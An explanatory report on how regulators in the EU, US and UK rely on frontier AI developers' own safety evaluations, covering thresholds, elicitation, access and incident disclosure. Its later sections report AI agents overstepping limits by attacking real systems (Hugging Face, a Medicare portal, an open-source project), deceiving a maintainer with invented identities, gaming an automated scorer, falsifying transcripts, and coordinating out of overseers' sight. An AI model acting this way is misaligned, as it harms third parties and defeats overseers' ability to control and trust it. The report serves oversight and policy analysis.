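# Regulators' Dependence on AI Developers' Own Safety Evaluations

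## What does a regulator receive when it reviews a frontier AI model?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI systems can currently do. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models on very large collections of text, code and images, then sell access to them. An ability that helps a programmer find faults in software may also help an intruder exploit them. Developers learn what a new model can do largely by testing it after they build it.

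Public bodies in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom now review frontier AI models for severe risks. The regulators among them work mostly from the developer's own documents: its risk policy, its account of the tests it ran and its summary of the results. Some state bodies also test models themselves, usually by agreement with the developer. A regulator's judgment of a model therefore depends largely on choices the developer made in producing this material, many of which the documents don't record.

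### Compute thresholds

A regulator needs a way to choose which models to review before anyone has tested them. Lawmakers in the EU and California chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies can count these operations. The EU AI Act's *Recital 112* also explains that developers allocate computing resources well before training, so a provider (the Act's word for a developer that offers its model in the EU) can notify the authorities early.

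Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *California SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and includes the computing power a developer uses for later fine-tuning. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the European presumption but not the Californian law.

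Neither number measures danger. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and anticipates that the threshold will change as algorithms and hardware improve. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, so a new model below the threshold may match an older one above it. The European rules allow for errors in both directions. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and a provider can contest the presumption by showing what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Both decisions depend on the model's abilities, and the evidence for those comes from tests.

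### Regulators and testers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a full regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, request access to a model for its own evaluations and impose fines, as the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* sets out. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August.

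Under California's AI safety law, the Office of Emergency Services collects reports of critical safety incidents and the Attorney General can pursue civil penalties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Neither office tests models under the law.

CAISSI, a unit of the US Commerce Department called CAISI until autumn 2026, only tests models. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers frequently give it models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to act on CAISSI's findings. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a larger state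 testing body, also lacks direct regulatory powers.

The two bodies that most often have access to an unreleased model cannot order its developer to do anything, while the bodies that can issue orders or seek penalties mainly review documents.

### From training run to system card

Suppose a large Californian company trains a model named Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations, enough to cross both thresholds. Heron and its scores are fictional.

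The company first decides which harms to look for. Some are set for it if it follows the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company draws up its own list of other risks.

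Developers record this step in a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, gives a typical entry in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*: a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy such weapons poses an intolerable risk unless sufficient safeguards are in place. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a complete example that the non-profit evaluator wrote for a hypothetical developer. Each developer sets its own thresholds. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has signatories define their own tiers of risk, justify them, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

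Heron's safety team then picks its evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one common format, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. The team chooses 40 such puzzles as a stand-in for attacks on real networks. It could have just checked that Heron scores lower than an older model already judged safe, or it could have run a much more demanding test in which people rehearse a long stretch of an attack with and without Heron's help. The Frontier Model Forum treats all of these as accepted methods and leaves the choice to the developer. The puzzles and the code that runs them normally stay inside the company.

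The version tested may differ from the one released. Engineers save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, during training. Under the Code, providers run lighter tests at trigger points they define and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. Heron's final version is late, so the team runs the cyber puzzles on a checkpoint three weeks older. UK AISI has considered a similar shortcut for its own pre-release work, and regards how closely two versions must match as an open scientific question. The company's logs identify the checkpoint, but whoever writes the report decides whether the public learns which one was tested.

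A model on its own only produces text, so the testers build a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. They give Heron a command line and two hours per puzzle. Building the harness is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. For example, Heron fails a puzzle when it has to answer immediately, but solves it once a tester lets it run its own code and read the error messages. Testers can also reword the instructions, train the model further on similar tasks or remove its safeguards. They decide when to stop, usually with a release date in mind. Configuration files and transcripts record what they tried.

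The team also chooses the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Heron gets ten attempts at each puzzle. It solves 14 of the 40 on its first attempt and 23 at least once in ten. Depending on the scoring rule, the company can correctly report 35 per cent or 57.5 per cent. Scoring a captured flag is mechanical, but grading open-ended written answers involves more choices. UK AISI grades them with a second language model, using a marking scheme from domain experts, and checks its grades against those of human experts. The record from this step is a table with one row per attempt.

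Senior staff then compare the score with the threshold. Heron's framework sets the threshold for high cyber risk at half the puzzles, so the model falls below it if only first attempts count and crosses it if ten attempts are allowed. If nobody settled the scoring rule in advance, whoever picks it also decides whether the model counts as high risk. UK AISI guards against this by writing down its scoring protocol and the form of its results before it receives a model, though it leaves the final prompts and settings open. At the company, an internal memo may record the reasoning behind the comparison, or only the people at the meeting may remember it.

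Last, the developer writes up the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Heron's card reports in one sentence that the model solved 35 per cent of the company's cyber puzzles and stayed below the threshold for high risk. That sentence does not mention the 400 transcripts, the harness, the older checkpoint or the second score behind it.

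How much of this information reaches a regulator depends on the jurisdiction. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office receives a Safety and Security Model Report from Code signatories before the model goes on the market. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* also requires providers to draw up technical documentation that covers evaluation strategies, results, criteria and metrics. In California the developer publishes "summaries" of its risk assessments and their results, and the California Legislature treats a system card that contains them as sufficient. The Office of Emergency Services also gets a confidential summary of the risks from the company's internal use of its models, by default every three months. Analysts at the California Assembly (2025) observed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Officials in Sacramento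 therefore start with the same sentence about Heron's cyber ability as the public does, while those in Brussels should have a fuller description, also written by the developer.

### Missing facts and unseen effort

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". In Heron's case, the deficit has two parts that are easy to confuse but need different remedies.

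One part consists of facts that the developer has and the regulator lacks, such as the 57.5 per cent score. That score is on file, and an official who knew of it could ask for it. The other part is effort that the regulator cannot observe. Nobody at the company trained Heron further on cyber tasks to see how far its score would rise, so no record of the answer exists. Economists make a similar distinction between hidden information, such as a driver's medical history that an insurer cannot see, and hidden action, such as how carefully he drives.

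Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that developers report the results of their safety evaluations to government together with the underlying code and data. Such a rule would help a great deal when a developer's report leaves out facts, but less when the testers made too little effort. A regulator with all 400 transcripts could see that the testers spent two days on the puzzles and used a simple harness, and might reasonably grow suspicious, but the transcripts would not show the score that a better team would have reached in two months.

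Low effort does not imply bad faith either. UK AISI sorts its own work into tiers: automated tests that take a few days, more hands-on testing over one to two weeks, and deep assessments with experts that can take several weeks. It has low confidence that the quickest tier shows the most a model can do. A company with a launch date faces the same trade-off between speed and confidence, and it also has a commercial interest in the result. A team can also combine the two faults by making a modest effort and then reporting the lower of its two scores.

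### The assumptions behind a bare result

Even if Heron's 35 per cent were reported completely and honestly, concluding that the model is safe to release would require further assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out to list them. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that works on catastrophic risk from AI. According to the paper, testers usually identify ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, try to get the model to perform them, and trigger some precaution if it succeeds. If it fails, the developer infers that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

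That inference holds only if the developer has thought of all the relevant routes to harm, the model cannot succeed at the real task without also succeeding at the proxy, and the testers have adequately elicited the model's abilities. If a model can breach a network without the skills tested in the 40 puzzles, its failure at the puzzles offers no reassurance. If any of the three assumptions is false, the 35 per cent measures only the model's performance on those puzzles.

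How well a developer can defend the assumptions depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart think the developer has a workable argument when the threat is misuse by outsiders. It can give its testers advantages that the public will not have, such as a version without safety training and the right to train it further, while ordinary users get only monitored access. If the better-equipped testers fail, outsiders probably will too. This argument doesn't work when the threat is a model that causes harm by acting on its own. There is no human attacker to measure the testers against, so they would have to come close to the true limit of what the model can do, and the model might underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart knew of no way to justify assuming full elicitation in this case.

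Developers also use tests of current models to make predictions about future ones, for which the paper lists seven more assumptions. One is that warning signs appear early enough. If a developer tests each time its training compute doubles, and the harmless precursor and the dangerous ability both emerge within a single doubling, the warning arrives at the same time as the danger. Barnett and Thiergart found no method for predicting the size of the gap between precursor and dangerous ability, or whether there is one.

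They conclude that regulators should require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications, and that development of high-risk systems should stop where the justifications fall short. The demand to stop development is much more contentious. Since they think nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions about autonomous models, their rule could halt work on those models until the science improves. A government unwilling to go that far can still ask developers for a list of their assumptions.AI's critics are not alone in this diagnosis, since UK AISI also considers the science too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe.

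The EU's Code partly does this by requiring signatories to justify their risk tiers and to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind their forecasts of when they will reach the next tier. A list of assumptions would commit Heron's developer to statements that somebody can check, although the developer would write the list itself and might fill it with stock phrases. The company would have to explain why it expects the released model to behave like a checkpoint three weeks older, admit that nobody trained the model further on cyber tasks, and argue that a model that solves a third of the puzzles could not help anyone breach a real network. An official without a laboratory can ask for the evidence on each point.

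## Why do regulators not run all the tests themselves?

An official who doubts the one sentence about Heron's cyber puzzles could check it by running the puzzles again, but most agencies have nobody who can do that. Testing a frontier model takes specialists and a lot of computing power, and the companies decide who gets access to a model before its release. The US government has testers with access, but it now keeps their results secret, so other regulators still have to rely on the developers' accounts.

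### People and money

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left within a week of taking the job in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office that oversees the centre, then became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent head in early November.

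Burns's departure points to a difficulty with recruitment, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them. UK AISI hires such people. Its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its senior scientists include former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But in Washington, according to reports cited by NDTV, officials forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

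UK AISI has a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff, according to its *About* page. The institute also has priority access to the government's supercomputers. In October the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same budget includes £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Some of Britain's new resources come from AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide a separate biosecurity programme with up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

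Financial Express reported that the European Union announced 38 more staff for its AI Office just before the Office's enforcement powers took effect in August. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest general-purpose models as small, and the pool of outside experts able to assess them as even smaller. It cites an estimate by the think tank Pour Demain that the Office will need at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. It is unclear how many of the 38 will work on those models.

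Extra staff also need money for computing. UK AISI found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If a poorly funded regulator insisted on testing Heron itself, the model might therefore score lower than it did in the developer's tests, and the regulator might be falsely reassured.

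Industry opinion is divided on strengthening government testing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and responsibility. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow the release of new models, whichever agency ran it.

### Access by agreement

A regulator doesn't need permission to test a model that is already on sale. An official in Sacramento could subscribe to Heron on launch day and type in the puzzles. But by then any harm could have begun, and the public version might refuse the requests, so the official would learn little from a low score about what the model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that customers also face limits on the number of requests they can send, which may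 leave a tester with too few attempts for a reliable result.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run these models without restrictions. Posts on UK AISI's *Blog* describe tests of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the strongest models are closed, and a government needs the developer's cooperation to test them properly.

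CAISSI gets this cooperation through agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The centre, then called CAISI, said that its more than 40 evaluations included some models that were still unreleased. Many of the models it receives have reduced safeguards, which avoids the problem of refusals. The agreements also allow tests on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

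A company that grants access still decides how much the testers see. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make these arrangements easier to compare:

- **AL1:** Evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but receive little information about it. The paper suggests this for minor updates and low-risk models.
- **AL2:** Evaluators also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial documentation. This suits a release with a large jump in ability.
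- **AL3:** Evaluators have white-box access, so they can inspect the model's internal activity and train it further themselves, and they receive comprehensive documentation. This suits a model whose release depends on the result.

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels correspond to the standards the Code mentions, from "best practice" upwards, but their reading does not bind the AI Office.

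Time matters as much as the level of access. Anthropic gave UK AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the paper. That is enough time only for the quickest of the institute's three tiers of testing.

Developers have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models. Even the probabilities available at AL2 can help an outsider work out a model's size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and even an honest one who works for several companies might carry one firm's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts can contain most of these risks, as similar measures do in other industries. The company's staff still have to set these up, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

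### The Commission's talks with Anthropic

In spring 2026, the European Commission's access to new AI models depended heavily on developers' goodwill. Anthropic had given only selected technology partners and security companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities. OpenAI approached the Commission to offer access to its own new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, but its spokesman said the talks had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that UK AISI was the only European authority that had tested Mythos directly.

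The episode doesn't show that Anthropic refused, because the spokesman avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested the model. The Commission also had not yet decided which of its departments would receive OpenAI's model, and the spokesman gave no details of how it would keep a model secure. A developer could reasonably hesitate to give a powerful hacking tool to an institution that had not settled these points.

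Since August the AI Office has been able to demand access to models under Article 92 of the AI Act, so it no longer has to wait for developers to offer it. It still needs somewhere safe to run the tests. In September, etailment reported that the Commission is building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about the work. The Commission has not said which models it will test there.

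### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives US intelligence and security officials the main role in reviewing frontier models. The review covers only the models' cyber abilities.

The order gave agencies until 1 August to create a classified benchmark, or set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities", a phrase the order doesn't define. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects a definition to come from the classified process.

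Suppose Heron's developer chooses to take part. During development, the company asks the government whether Heron counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other agencies. The government has no deadline for replying and shares the test results with the company only "as appropriate".

If the director designates Heron, the company can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or other critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together. This limited release may come well before the public one.

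The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer stayed out, the secret criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. Earlier drafts of the order reportedly allowed 90 days for review. The agencies must also pay for the work from their existing budgets. The benchmark measures cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify merely for being able to help someone build a biological weapon.

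Developers have some incentive to cooperate anyway, because a company that declines a voluntary review has to consider what the government might do next. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, citing national security. Wilson Sonsini points out that the president can still demand information from companies, as the Biden administration did under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry.

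### Secrecy

CAISI used to publish its assessments of models. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop while agencies put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House also had it remove its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The testers kept working for the government. In July, CAISI and UK AISI reported on UK AISI's website that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, trailed the leading closed US models in cyber ability. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre's own reports had stopped.

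In October, officials planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. If the plan goes ahead, one of the officials who halted publication will directly supervise some of the people who do the testing.

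The testing procedure is secret, as are the results. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) reports, citing Axios, that the government decided in August not to publish its framework for voluntary testing, so outsiders do not know which companies it has invited or what criteria it applies.

There are good arguments for keeping parts of the testing secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help a criminal do the same. A developer that knew the benchmark's tasks could tune its model to stay just below the threshold. Companies may also share more with testers who can keep information confidential. Separately, some supporters of the move to the White House think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

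Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that the government should withhold details that would help attackers. He argues that it could still publish its definitions and general criteria, without which outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because the tests were sound or because its developer had friends in the administration. His argument is convincing for definitions and criteria, since a definition of "covered frontier model" is of little use to a hacker. The case for publishing individual scores is weaker, because attackers can also use a high cyber score to choose which model to try.

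The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the different objection that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Their review would take time, but it would provide a second check on the tests without making them public.

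Secrecy in Washington also keeps test results from regulators elsewhere. If CAISSI found that Heron solved far more puzzles than its system card reports, California's Attorney General would have no way of knowing unless a federal official passed the finding on.

### What UK AISI found in summer 2026

UK AISI has money, early access to models and the freedom to publish what it finds. In late July it tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, in a total of 122 runs. Each AI agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The testers gave the agents internet access and, with the developers' agreement, switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

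According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

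The transcripts belonged to UK AISI, so reporting this behaviour did not depend on a developer's choice. UK AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The testers used Mythos 5 in 43 runs, including nine of the 10 that showed this behaviour. These numbers do not give a reliable rate, because the runs were not independent of each other. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused.

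UK AISI's set-up also contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The institute is unsure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. Faulty instructions cannot be the full explanation, since agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

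The first of these actions took place on 25 July, and UK AISI noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran, but has since begun adding one, along with tighter limits on internet access. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and still took three days to notice, so a regulator building its first test environment will need to budget for containment as well as for testers.

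In September UK AISI reported on its tests of OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which this time used simulated targets. Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

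## How long can a developer know of a problem before a regulator does?

In July 2026, UK AISI took three days to notice that agents in its own tests were acting against real people. AI developers have taken longer to notice similar incidents, and regulators have mostly learned of them from the companies. Part of the delay in regulators finding out comes before the company notices what its model did, and better monitoring can shorten that part. The rest comes while the company decides whom to tell and when.

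### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were running on two OpenAI models, whose cyber abilities OpenAI was testing with some of their safeguards switched off. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
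| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a shared message board and going online without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to a cyber test and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that an internal server is compromised and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
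| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected the intrusion itself, discloses it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents and informs Hugging Face |
| By 21 July | OpenAI informs the European Commission |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

The date of the notice to the Commission is an inference. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day, so the Commission probably learned of it no more than a day before the public did.

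OpenAI was fairly quick if the delay is measured from the attack. It informed the Commission within about ten days of the break-in, and almost as soon as it knew its own agents were responsible. Measured from the first warning in late May, the delay was about eight weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

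It is hard to say when OpenAI knew, because different employees knew different things. On-call staff had connected the agents' message board to a cyber test by 27 June. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board, or understand its importance, in early July. A regulator measuring a company's delay therefore has to decide whose knowledge counts.

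The Commission also had to wait for details. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

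### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

The delay was much longer in Australia. On 18 June, OpenAI agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Depending on which day in August the access was noticed, it had gone undetected for 44 to 74 days, and OpenAI then took 10 to 40 days to notify the government. Even 10 days is much longer than the day or so it took in July, but by the time of the July notification, Hugging Face had already investigated and announced the break-in. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and saw that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

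Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident happened in April, at least three months before the public learned of it. The Commission heard before the public did, but the official who confirmed this did not say how long before. These dates do not show how long Anthropic took to notice the incidents and how long it then waited to report them.

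### Volunteered and discovered information

The companies deserve credit for much of what regulators now know. The AI Office could not demand anything until 2 August, and both had briefed the Commission by then. OpenAI also published much more than a company trying to hide its mistakes would have had to. Its technical report runs to 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and includes embarrassing facts such as the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

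Holz concluded in an editorial in *Science* in August that outsiders had no means of discovering these events or of checking what the companies said about them. This is a little too strong for the July attack. Hugging Face discovered the break-in without OpenAI's help and found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it might eventually have identified the culprit. But it could not have known about the earlier alerts inside OpenAI.

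Outsiders have also uncovered one incident themselves. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a notice board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The researchers could see the edits because the pages were public. A Commission spokesman confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but would not say when it arrived.

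In September the Commission said the AI Office was aware of another OpenAI incident, known as "RubyGems", and was in contact with the company, which had not filed a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the AI Act is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

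These cases cannot show how long the delay typically is, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. If neither the developer nor the victim has noticed an agent's intrusion, the delay is longer than in any of these cases, and nobody can count that intrusion yet.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI allowed outsiders to examine part of the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

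The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. From these they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In July OpenAI had said that the models broke in to get the solutions to their test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks.

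There were too many transcripts for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". The records had faults too. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, and some activity was missing from the data.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and for commercial reasons it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

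The investigators also did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. METR admits that this concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but stands by its findings. A regulator with a right to the same records would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite it back.

METR's work does little to help measure the delay. The May warnings fell outside the agreed dates, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the scope. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. The evidence for what OpenAI's staff knew in May, June and early July therefore comes from the company's own account.

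For a fuller inquiry, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They could then look for the training that encouraged the behaviour and judge whether the developer's remedy would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

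### Models that stay inside the company

A model that OpenAI had never released carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model". A week later the company said the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Outsiders could not check either description, but the difference matters to a regulator because the AI Office's Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, which may never happen with a prototype.

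Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only by its developer's staff is hard for outsiders to see because it lacks the customer complaints, outside research and competitor comparisons that a model on sale attracts. It may also be more dangerous, because employees often work with versions that comply with any request. The company may let the model change its own software or start training runs, which it would not allow a customer's chatbot to do.

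To show that the law covers such a model, an official who suspects it exists may need to know how much compute went into training it, what it can do and how the company uses it. But the official may have the power to demand those facts only after showing that the law covers the model. Suppose Heron's developer trains a stronger successor and gives it only to its own engineers. The size of the training run might bring the model under the law, but only the company knows how large the run was.

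Kwon and Casper find the clearest example in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers of advanced AI, but officials would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill's ban on deployment would apply only once a model left its developer's custody. A company could therefore ignore the bill and use a powerful model internally for years, unless an employee reported it.

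New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, partly addresses the problem by requiring large developers to register with the state. California has no such register. A register would help most with companies that regulators had never heard of, but officials already know that OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models. They need to know which models these companies are using internally and what those models can do, and Kwon and Casper point out that New York's register will not include this information.

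The EU's AI Office mainly receives a developer's safety framework for models that stay inside the company, without detailed test results, according to Kwon and Casper. Lawyers also disagree about how far the AI Act reaches. Some told Euronews that the Act's research exemption excludes testing, Constantin reports. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines arguments on both sides and sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use.

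Internal models can also change faster than companies report on them. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains every day in February. Each change is small, and the company decides whether any is important enough to disclose. The eight weeks between the first warning at OpenAI and the public announcement could fall entirely between two of California's quarterly summaries.

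### What developers could disclose

Regular reports would be more useful if the law specified their contents. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose questions under four headings:

- **Capabilities:** How is the internal model related to those on sale, and is it much stronger in areas such as cyber offence? How does it score on public tests of AI research and programming? What share of the company's internal computing does it use?
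- **Usage:** What tasks does it perform, and for how long does it work without human direction? How much of its work on training new models does a human expert review?
- **Safety mitigations:** How does the company monitor the model, and has it tested whether the model can fool the monitors?
- **Governance:** Who may use the model, and for what? How does the company respond to worrying behaviour?

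The paper suggests updating the test scores after each major change to the model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. An update triggered by a major change could reach a regulator sooner than a quarterly summary.

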